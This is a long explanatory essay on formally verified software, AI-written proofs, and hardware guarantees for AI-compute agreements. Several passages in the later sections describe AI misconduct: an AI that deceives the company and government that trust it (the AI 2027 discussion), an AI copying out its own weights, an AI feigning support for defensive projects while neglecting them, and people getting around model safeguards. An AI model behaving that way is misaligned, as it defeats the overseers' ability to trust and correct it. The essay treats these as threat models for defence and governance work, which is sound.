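Compilers provide a better comparison, because the same tool has tested both verified and unverified ones. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, which Xavier Leroy wrote together with a proof that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program does. In 2011 John Regehr reported on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and looks for compilers that translate them incorrectly. It had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert.

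Csmith found bugs in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which Leroy had not yet verified, and in its description of the hardware. The proof had assumed that both were correct. Regehr's test is stronger evidence for formal verification than the helicopter flights, because only the compilers without proofs had the kind of bug that CompCert's proof ruled out.

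Verification led to only a small loss of speed. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 7 per cent slower than those compiled with gcc, a standard compiler, at gcc's first level of optimisation, and 12 per cent slower than at its second. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, against 206 for a comparable unverified microkernel. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers usually gain speed by adding shortcuts for common cases, but each shortcut is more code to prove, so the verifiers stopped optimising once their systems were fast enough.

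### The price of a million lines

Labour was a much bigger obstacle. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, from May 2026, puts the cost of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That gives the following rate:

- 9,300 lines / 27 person-years ≈ 344 lines per person-year
- 1,000,000 lines / 344 ≈ 2,900 person-years

Ten people could therefore verify a million lines in a year only if the cost fell about 290-fold.

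Fisher and colleagues give a lower figure for seL4. They count two person-years for designing and writing it, eleven for the proof, and nine for improving the tools. A later project would not have to repeat the work on the tools, so thirteen may be the fairer number. For about 10,000 lines, that is roughly 770 lines per person-year, and the effort per line would then have to fall about 130-fold. The published figures for CompCert differ by a similar factor, from three person-years in the HACMS paper to six in ARIA's call.

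Both calculations optimistically assume that a program a hundred times as long costs a hundred times as much to verify. A million lines is a little over a hundred pieces the size of seL4, which form more than 5,000 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that someone has to prove harmless. Fisher and colleagues suspect that seL4 cost more than CompCert partly because of such interactions. A compiler is a chain of separate steps, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel all depend on one another. A microkernel is also harder to specify than a compiler, which only has to preserve the meaning of the program it receives.

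A million lines is also a small amount of code. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts in formal methods at under 5,000 worldwide. If all of them had worked at ARIA's rate for seL4, they would have verified about 1.7 million lines a year. Google's codebase alone, at several billion lines, would have taken them more than a thousand years.

The HACMS researchers concluded that people should verify the parts of a system that protect the rest, such as microkernels, compilers and cryptographic code, instead of trying to verify everything. Those parts can then isolate the unverified code, as seL4 isolated Linux. The researchers also advised writing a program and its proof together rather than verifying existing software, because programmers can then choose the version that is easier to prove.

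### From single functions to whole projects

AI could reduce the labour cost by writing proofs, because a proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it, a task the paper calls *vericoding*. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. They gave nine general-purpose models five attempts per task on most tasks, and after each failure the model received the checker's error messages.

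Between them, the nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. They solved 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures, which ARIA quotes in its call, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved about 68 per cent in Dafny, 31 in Verus and 18 in Lean.

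Most tasks required one function, and typical solutions were under 100 lines. Some successes were also less meaningful than they appeared because the specifications were flawed. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample by hand and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poor translations of the original problem. The models wrote programs easily and mostly failed on the proofs.

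Those scores are now out of date, and scores were already rising fast at the time. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later. Harder tests have followed, including *AlgoVeri* (2026), which tested models on the same classical algorithms in all three languages, so differences between problems could not explain the gap. Dafny was still the easiest, and models still struggled significantly with Verus and Lean. The leading models could use long reasoning to repair a complicated proof, while the open models soon stopped improving.

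*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects rather than single functions. Ye and colleagues translated 43 real software projects, including distributed systems and blockchain protocols, into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent had to write every function and prove every specification. The best agent finished 27 projects, but it could not prove any of the specifications in the hardest ones. For ten projects, no agent succeeded even when it was given working code and had only to write the proofs.

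The agents failed mostly where a fact had to hold across several parts of a project. They worked on each specification separately, whereas human experts first prove general results that many proofs can share. On the harder projects, they also rewrote some functions in ways that broke the proofs of others. These failures support the suspicion that the work of verification grows faster than the length of the code. On easier projects, being free to write their own code helped the agents, because they could replace a complicated algorithm with a simple one that met the same specification.

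### An operating system in 102 days

People can supply the overall plan that the agents lack. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its 6,657-line kernel is a little shorter than seL4, but it runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system. The work took 102 days, including the time spent inventing the method.

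The proof starts from a detailed model of the processor and applies to the exact bytes that go into the computer's memory, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In one example, a user types a command to print "hello world". Unless something goes wrong, such as running out of memory, the system can print only "hello world" in reply. The theorem covers every way the cores, disk and interrupts can overlap in time, as well as a power cut at any moment.

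A proof checker checked the agents' proofs, which run to about 1.6 million lines, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read them. But they designed the main layers of the argument and many of the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

If both of them worked full-time for the 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years:

- 6,657 lines / 0.56 person-years ≈ 12,000 lines per person-year
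- 1,000,000 lines / 12,000 ≈ 84 person-years

This is about 35 times the rate in ARIA's figure for seL4, or 15 times the rate in Fisher and colleagues' lower estimate. At this rate, ten people would need a little over eight years for a million lines, so the effort per line would have to fall about another eightfold for them to finish in one year. This again assumes, optimistically, that total effort grows only in proportion to length.

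The comparison is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have years of experience with verified systems, and few teams could have directed the agents as well. Their theorem also gives a weaker security guarantee than seL4's, because it does not rule out one program leaking data to another. It does not require the system to produce any output either, so a computer that never produced any would satisfy it. They checked that the system produces output by running it. On the other hand, their proof covers more of the hardware than most, and they had to build their tools from scratch.

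They also ignored the HACMS advice about existing software. Nobody had written xv6 with verification in mind, and they changed very little apart from fixing bugs. While working on the proof, they found 11 bugs in a system that people had studied for years, some of which could crash the kernel. They found another in the official model of the processor, which was part of the trusted computing base. If they had missed it, the proof would have applied to a processor that differed slightly from the real one.

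Most of the software that needs protecting is old, so this may matter more than the speed. But the proof has 240 lines for every line of code, compared with about 48 for seL4, and the owners will need agents to repair it each time somebody adds a feature. There is not yet much experience of what that costs for a large system that changes constantly.

### ARIA's £20m test

ARIA's call offers £20m to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for software that people depend on. Three to six "Blue Teams", each with about £2.5m to £3.5m, will build components and prove their main security properties, and a separate Red Team will attack the results. A typical Blue Team has two to four people and can expect to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle.

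Each cycle lasts eight weeks. The Blue Team builds and verifies software for six weeks while the Red Team watches. The Red Team then attacks it for a week, and in the last week the Blue Team studies the Red Team's report and picks a new target with ARIA. Short cycles let ARIA set more ambitious targets as the AI improves. They also limit what the Blue Team can attempt in one cycle, since the work on xv6 took almost fifteen weeks.

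ARIA's attackers will also have less time than DARPA's, with one week to work on several systems at once, compared with six weeks in HACMS. They can study the design at length beforehand, and ARIA expects them to use AI, but a component that survives the week will still need a longer trial before anyone uses it to protect a power station.

ARIA gives six examples of suitable targets. None of them would cover a whole system:

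| Target | What the proof should establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a private network that uses the WireGuard protocol | Only authorised devices can find and reach the machines they are allowed to use | The encrypted connection itself, and checks on who people are |
| The part of an SSH server (for logging in to remote computers) that faces the network | Bad input cannot corrupt memory, and nobody gets in without a complete login | The cryptography and the operating system |
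| A server for TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic | Attackers cannot force weaker settings or pass as someone else | The cryptography, the operating system and the hardware |
| The output path of an AI system | Every output and tool call goes through all the required checks | Whether each check reaches the right verdict |
| A proof checker's kernel | It accepts only valid proofs | The tools and AI systems that write the proofs |
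| A confined environment for AI agents | An agent can use only the files, tools and connections that people have given it | Whether people gave it too much |

Many of these targets sit at a gateway, so one verified component could protect much of the old software behind it. A flaw in SSH, for example, can expose millions of servers. Breitner's verified proof checker is already a step towards the fifth target.

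ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026. The programme ends in November 2027, so any team that started in September has time for about seven cycles. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further round for Blue Teams, with a deadline of 31 October. In early December ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", and it had published no results, so for now xv6 is better evidence than anything from the call.

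### Finding bugs and translating old code

People can also use AI to make software safer without proving much about it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, aims to secure critical software by finding its flaws before attackers do. ARIA's call reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone could have used the flaw to crash a machine just by connecting to it.

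An AI can look for bugs in almost any existing program without a formal specification. It can also notice kinds of mistake that the specification's authors never considered, such as the route through the water company's web server. But the search doesn't show how many bugs are left. If a program has 200 exploitable bugs and the defenders fix 95 per cent of them, ten remain. An attacker's AI with a 20 per cent chance of finding each of those ten has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8^10). The defenders can search again with a better model, and may eventually fix every bug in a small program, but they have to repeat the search whenever the program changes or the attackers' models improve.

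The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would use AI to translate widely used open-source code from C and C++ into Rust. Ordinary Rust code cannot read or write outside its own memory. If the list-adding program were in Rust and had the wrong `i <= n`, it would stop with an error at position n instead of exposing the password. Translation therefore removes a whole class of bugs, including ones nobody has found, and needs no separate specification for each program.

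A program that an AI has translated into Rust can still have serious flaws. It can let in a user with the wrong password, and if it stops with an error, that may be enough to bring down a service. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's protections in marked sections of code, and low-level software often requires this. The AI might accidentally change the program's behaviour, and tests will not catch every change. Even a perfect translation would keep the original program's mistakes in logic.

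HACMS resembled this proposal more than its reputation suggests. Much of the quadcopter's protection came from rewriting code in a language that prevents memory errors, and full proofs of correctness covered only a few central parts. Other guarantees of this kind also take little effort to obtain. Infer, a tool that Facebook built, could check a change to the company's apps in under ten minutes in 2017, but it checked for only two common kinds of error.

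For most old software, bug-finding is the only one of these methods that can help within weeks. Translation takes longer but does not have to be repeated each time attackers get a better model. Full verification makes most sense for the small components that contain an attacker who has broken into the rest of the system. The HACMS helicopter needed this protection because everyone expected its Linux side to be compromised.

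### Attacks that leave the proofs intact

Even perfect software would not stop most of the damage from cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost comes from "pure cyber" attacks, in which the attacker only sends data to a machine and exploits the way its code behaves. The rest involves other methods, such as tricking employees or tampering with software before it reaches the customer. If verified software stopped every pure cyber attack, some attackers would switch to these methods. ARIA bases its estimate on industry reports about breaches, so it may not match the share of costs exactly.

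The estimate also describes the recent past, and AI is making software flaws easier to find, so without better defences the purely cyber share could grow. ARIA argues that closing off these attacks would let defenders concentrate on the others. It puts the benefit at a trillion pounds a year or more, but that assumes stopping such attacks everywhere, and six teams with a few components each will achieve far less.

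Cryptography is a different sort of limit, because here the attacker only sends data. ARIA's examples for SSH and TLS assume that the cryptography works. Verified cryptographic libraries exist, but their proofs can show only that a program carries out an algorithm correctly, not that the algorithm is hard to break. Nobody has proved that the public-key methods protecting most internet traffic are hard to break. People trust them because many experts have tried to break them and failed.

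On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had discovered them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so more careful programming would not have avoided them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's new *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

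Such a weakness could undermine a verified system like the HACMS quadcopter. If the quadcopter's credentials relied on an algorithm that an attacker could break, the attacker could forge an order that looked exactly like one from the operator. All three theorems about the quadcopter would still be true, but the one about valid messages would help the attacker, because it guarantees that the order reaches the motors. The geofence does not depend on knowing who gave the order, so it might still keep the aircraft in its area, as long as no message could change the limits.

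The remedy is to replace the algorithm. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, which does not share these weaknesses, but like the algorithms they replace, they "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", as Anthropic and OpenAI say of cryptographic systems in general. The owners of a verified server would have to install the new algorithms and prove the new code correct. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027.

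## Which routes to catastrophe hardening closes and which it leaves open

With new cryptography, a verified quadcopter would again obey only its owner, but a terrorist could buy a different drone. A secure component prevents a catastrophe only if it blocks an attacker who has no easy way around it. Engineers can judge whether each component meets the first condition, but the second depends on everything the component's owner does not control.

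Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore protect chokepoints, the places that many attacks have to pass through. In their example, a group wants to release a deadly virus over a city. The group uses an AGI to design the virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with AI-controlled drones, and then promotes its cause with social media bots. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a barrier at every stage. An AI that designs molecules could pass on only designs proven safe for people. Data-centre chips would run only certified programs. DNA synthesisers would need a proof of safety to start, and drones would need one to take off. Social media account holders would have to prove that they are human.

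They call such a barrier a *provable contract*, which is in effect a gatekeeper built into secure hardware. Tegmark (2023) set a very high standard for these barriers in *Provably Safe AI*. He said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, so the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

Most of the protection would have to come from securing the synthesiser. Blocking the bots would save nobody from the virus, and a group without drones could find another way to spread it.

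### A DNA synthesiser that turns down orders

The synthesiser needs a rule for deciding which orders to accept, and people have proposed at least three:

| Rule | What people have to specify | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Make only DNA that comes with a proof of harmlessness | Every way in which DNA could hurt someone | Blocks nearly everything, because nobody can write the proofs |
| Make nothing on a list of dangerous sequences | The list, and how close a match counts | Misses pathogens that nobody has listed |
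| Make only DNA on an approved list | The list, and who may add to it | Blocks new research until somebody approves it |

The virus example requires proofs of harmlessness, and Dickson directed much of his criticism at that requirement. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replied that the aim was only to have synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has since said he had in mind an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up.

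With either kind of list, programmers can state exactly what they need to prove, which is that no order reaches synthesis until the checker has compared it with the list, and that nobody can change the list without the right credentials. The board still needs biological judgment to decide what goes on the list. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs of safety only move the problem into the world model, and here they would move it to the board. That is still useful, because the board can spend weeks on a difficult sequence and the machine will then apply its decision every time.

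Both lists are used to check pieces of DNA one at a time, as the water company's first firewall checked packets, so they can miss individually harmless pieces that may be dangerous when combined. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover everything a customer has bought from any supplier, so competing suppliers would have to share their records.

An approved list would also cause trouble in an epidemic, because vaccine developers would need sequences from a virus that nobody had seen a month earlier. The board would therefore need a fast procedure for emergencies, and attackers would try to abuse it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that AGIs may persuade, bribe or blackmail any small group with the power to cause a catastrophe.

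Someone could also open the machine and wire around the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and make the device erase its cryptographic keys or destroy dangerous materials inside it. They admit that an attacker could then disable machines by triggering the sensors on purpose, and they list proofs of tamper detection among the open problems. Neither the checker nor the sensors would affect older synthesisers or stop someone from stealing a finished virus from a laboratory.

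### Networks, stolen models and machines

The barrier against network intrusion would be a verified gateway or microkernel like the one that withstood DARPA's attackers. Besides trickery and tampered software, ARIA's call excludes two ways around such a barrier, misconfiguration and physical side channels (such as measuring a chip's power use to work out a secret key). Misconfiguration is especially awkward because the proof still holds. If an administrator accidentally gives every visitor access to the pumps, a verified gateway will grant that access as configured.

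AI models are also a target. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. ARIA invites teams to prove that the systems running AI models keep the weights secret. The proof might show, for example, that no program with an outside connection can read them. This would stop a hacker, or an AI that tried to send out a copy of itself, but not people who have permission to handle the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro write that when Meta gave academics access to one of its language models, the weights were on the internet within a week.

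Protecting the weights is also of limited use if other people can soon download an equally capable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts models with public weights 3 to 12 months behind the best ones, depending on the ability. If that gap stays the same, perfect protection would keep a leading model's abilities out of publicly downloadable models for about that long.

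For drones, power stations and weapons, the barrier is a controller that acts only under conditions its owners have specified, like the geofence on DARPA's helicopter. Some real barriers have been very weak. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proper controller would stop a hijacker, but not an attacker who builds their own drones, so Tegmark and Omohundro also want controllers on drone factories. The controller also depends on its sensors. If its rule is to launch only in response to an attack, a false radar picture could trigger a launch. Several independent sensors would make it harder to trigger a launch this way, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a sensor's readings are correct.

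### Fraud, persuasion and lawful power

Suppose a finance clerk gets a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the chief executive and asks for an urgent payment. A verified payment system could require a cryptographic signature from the executive's own device, so the fake call would fail. The system would not help if an AI had persuaded the real executive to request the payment. Requiring proof that a human runs each social media account has the same limit, because it can keep out bots but not people who believe what a bot has told them.

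A filter for false or manipulative messages would need a specification of what counts as misleading, and Dickson explains why that specification is hard to write. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on whether the user emails it to a friend or puts it in a political speech, so the engineers would not know whose mind to model.

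Hardening is weakest against an AI that people have put in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that in one version ends with an AI killing humanity. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says that just before this ending, the company that built the AI and the US government both trust it, while it is deceiving them. Such an AI would have valid credentials for everything it needed. Verified systems would reliably carry out its orders, and after people discovered their mistake, the same security would make it harder for them to take back control.

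Tegmark and Omohundro would use further provable contracts to govern who can change the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. A vote requirement could stop a single official from handing over control, but not a majority that had been won over. They concede that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

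### Does defence have the advantage?

ARIA argues that attackers currently have the advantage in cyberspace only because of the way people write software. Defenders have to secure every entrance because an attacker needs only one chain of flaws. But an attacker who can only send data to a machine depends on the machine doing something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify everything the machine may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

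Tegmark and Omohundro reason correctly that, for any exact safety property of a computer, there is either a proof that it holds or a way to break it, because a computer has a finite number of states. For example, a very simple electronic lock with 10 bits of memory has 2^10 = 1,024 states. Its designer can check them all, which will either prove that nobody can open the lock without the code or reveal a way to do so. The same logic applies to large computers, although they have far too many states to list.

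In practice, the designer also needs an exact description of the machine. ARIA notes that official processor descriptions are often hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two manufacturers may interpret differently. Encryption also relies on an unproven assumption, as the weaknesses that AI found in December 2026 showed. The argument therefore supports the view that defenders can win a purely digital contest, but not that they are winning now.

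Hardening does not carry over from computers to biology. People design computers, so they can decide what a computer should do and replace one they cannot secure. Nobody designed the human body or has a complete description of it, and no one can send eight billion people an update overnight. A body also has to breathe the air around it, whereas a computer can drop any message that breaks the rules.

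People are vulnerable in a similar way, because they learn from strangers by letting what they hear change their beliefs. A filter that blocked every message capable of changing someone's mind would block lies, but also most education.

### Defensive accelerationism

Where exact specifications aren't possible, people can still choose which technologies to develop faster. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2023 that they favour those that help defence more than attack. He called the idea d/acc, for *defensive accelerationism*, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. His update *d/acc* (2025) links defence to democracy by arguing that when attacking is easy, people live in danger until someone strong enough to protect them takes charge, perhaps permanently. Defences that work no matter who is in charge reduce the need for such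 a protector.

Few of the defences Buterin has in mind involve proofs. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he considers how to stop an engineered epidemic. He supposes that better air in buildings cuts transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if none of them are immune, so the average would fall to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would die out or barely keep going.

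How much these defences reduce transmission depends on how widely people install them. If only half of infections would otherwise happen in buildings with clean air, transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5 per cent of its old level, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined reduction is then about 7, and each person with measles still infects about two others. A virus engineered to spread better than measles could also keep spreading despite these defences.

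Clean air has a great advantage over a synthesiser's list because it doesn't require anyone to know what the next pathogen will be. An air filter can catch a virus that nobody has anticipated, as long as the virus is airborne. Buterin admits that these methods would not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life.

Buterin also names three conditions for such defences to work against a hostile AI that leads all others. It must not control all the world's police and other security forces, it must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have convinced people that they don't need to defend themselves. Verified software helps directly only against hacking. To counter persuasion, Buterin would give people, or at least politicians and other decision-makers, AI assistants that are loyal to them and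 warn them about attempts to manipulate them. Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

Useful defences may also arrive late or not at all. In response to such hopes, Yudkowsky asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced delusions, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Kokotajlo added that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it is not feasible for everyone to wear body armour.

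The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that all this might take half a century, while AGI might be three years away. His update therefore adds ways to encourage defence and gain time. The law could make the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks liable for the harm it does, which would give the water company a strong reason to fix its firewall. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

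### The route that nobody modelled

Buterin considered the AI's possible weapons one at a time and argued that each might fail. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thought this was the wrong way to reason about a superintelligence, because whatever method it chose would probably be better than any that people could think of. This is the most serious objection to hardening. A much more capable adversary will look for whatever the defenders left out of their models, so they can learn little from a list of closed routes about the one it will use.

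The best reply is that closing the easy routes makes an attack harder and gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time. An attempt then has about a 6 per cent chance of working (0.5^4). If hardening halves the chance of success at every step, the figure falls to 0.4 per cent. A persistent attacker would still have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. But suppose each failure has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then stop the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps trying now succeeds 57 per cent of the time without hardening and 7 per cent with it.

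Hardening works best against people who misuse AI, because they have limited money and skill, they make mistakes, and the police can arrest them. Barriers outside the AI are especially valuable against these people because those inside it are unreliable. According to Casper and Mindermann, who wrote with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, AI systems have overtaken experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and people can consistently get around the safeguards. A DNA synthesiser that checks its orders works the same way whichever AI designed the sequence. Casper and Mindermann now treat society's resilience as a research area of its own, partly because efforts to prevent misuse have not been enough, and they recommend work on screening DNA orders worldwide.

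A misaligned AI of moderate ability would need computers, money and probably human helpers, and hardened systems would make it more difficult to get them unnoticed. Buterin adds that even imperfect defences can deter an AI that already has a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose if an attack even partly fails. This works only if the AI expects people to be able to punish it after a failure.

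Such an AI might also be the one that people ask to build the defences. Kokotajlo expects it to make a show of supporting many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that could stop it. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising projects. If they listed a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant, since an AI can have innocent reasons for different priorities. Machine-checked proofs help here, though they have no equivalent for vaccines. An AI can withhold a proof or choose an unimportant target, but it cannot pass off a broken firewall as a verified one unless the checker or the specification is faulty.

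The arithmetic about repeated attempts is little reassurance against a superintelligence, which may need only one attempt, by a route nobody is watching. Buterin's case depends on the defenders having an AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and he says defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too much, and concludes that the world's most powerful AIs must be aligned. Davidson thinks six months would matter less, because an AI takeover and the construction of defences would both involve years of physical work. But slow construction may hurt the defenders more, since they would have to refit most of the world's buildings, while an attacker with a new pathogen might need only one laboratory.

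## How verified hardware and proofs could support agreements between rivals

Hardened infrastructure is weak against an AI that is far ahead of everyone else's. Rival governments may therefore prefer to agree that nobody will build one, but each would worry that the other was building one in secret.

### Why rivals who want restraint may still race

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives an example with two countries. From one country's point of view, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

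Suppose the country gives a score of 100 to surviving in a world that it leads, 50 to a world that its rival leads, 75 to something in between, and 0 to extinction. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Its expected scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 |

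The country does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and neither side needs a threat of punishment to keep holding back while the other does. But the country can't see what its rival is doing. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival is secretly racing, holding back scores 39 and racing scores 41. Both countries may then race, although both would prefer that neither did. If a reliable check lowered that chance to 10 per cent, holding back would score about 63 and racing about 49.

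Better information does not always stop rivals from racing. A country that scores its own leadership at 100, a shared world at 50 and its rival's leadership at 0 does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though it prefers restraint by both to a race. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, so an agreement has to make cheating fail or leave the cheater worse off. Carlsmith adds that a government may not want an agreement if it does not believe in the danger.

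### Showing compliance without giving away secrets

Suppose two rival countries agree that nobody may use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. The obvious way to check compliance is for each country to let the other's inspectors read its training code, data and model weights, but those are what each most wants to hide.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. If the colours differ, Ann can always tell whether he swapped them. If they are the same, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

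Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the same principle to a language model that its developer keeps secret:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how the model responds to dangerous requests.
2. The developer hands over a *commitment*, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can no longer change them without the change showing.
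3. Only now does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them.
4. The developer runs the test and produces a proof that the model with this fingerprint gets this score.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (pieces of words), and checking the proof took less than half a second.

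Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run on the same hardware would take about 250 years. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only the finished model.

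Even a proof of training that took little compute would cover only the model the developer chose to present. The rival mainly wants to know whether there is another one, and to find out, someone has to account for all the chips that could have trained it.

### A chip that keeps accounts and can refuse work

Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provably compliant hardware*. Every AI chip would carry a provable contract, like the one they want in DNA synthesisers, and would refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets the chip's specification. The idea of attaching proofs to software goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. These chips could enforce a precise rule, such as a limit on operations, but not a vague one like "train only safe models".

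*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed design. ARIA commissioned it, and it started from an idea of davidad's. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler computer called the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt and sign it with a secret key.

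The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the chip's work. If three chips contribute to a model, their receipts show how many operations each performed. The processors can add these up and reveal only that the total was below the limit. They can also record which data went into a model and which other chips received its weights.

Receipts for permitted work can then show that too little computing capacity was left for forbidden work. For example, a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, can do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If receipts for permitted work and idle time cover 99 per cent of these, the remaining 2.6 × 10^23 are too few for a forbidden run. But after four months at that rate, the unexplained operations would just exceed the limit, so the receipts have to cover very nearly all of the capacity.

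A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from that computer. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

The guarantee processor can enforce rules as well as report. It could block the next step of a training run that has reached its limit, or stop the chip when its licence expires. It could also keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips can run them. It cannot detect what people do with the results, since a search for flaws in a bank's software involves the same computation whether the owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

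If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret key, as the DNA synthesiser would. It can then no longer sign receipts, and the rival notices that they are missing. A harsher version also blows microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains when each is necessary. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking what a country has already done, since a country that cheats in secret fears discovery. Enforcing a promise about the future requires the destructive version, because a country that no longer cared about discovery could otherwise disconnect the guarantee processors and keep using the chips.

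The complete system was still a design in 2025. Some AI chips could already encrypt their data and attest to how they were set up, and researchers had used such features to prototype a test in which neither the model's owner nor the tester saw the other's secrets. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older chips in frontier development. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware would be quicker, but those safeguards would be easier to defeat.

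### Does the guarantee describe the machine that is running?

Dickson's objection that a valid proof may not describe the machine in front of the buyer is even more serious between rivals. In the zkLLMPoT protocol, a developer could commit to a harmless model, prove that it passes every test, and then run a different one. The proof also concerns a copy of the model with rounded weights, because proving things about an exact copy takes more computation.

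A guarantee processor could close this gap by taking the fingerprint of the weights the chip is using and signing it along with each answer. The rival then has to trust the chip, which may come from a factory in the other country. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, monitoring the factories, and having experts take apart a random sample of chips to compare them with the design. If one chip in a hundred has a hidden circuit, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such chip (1 − 0.99^300). But the experts can only sample chips they know about, and they have to recognise the circuit when they see it.

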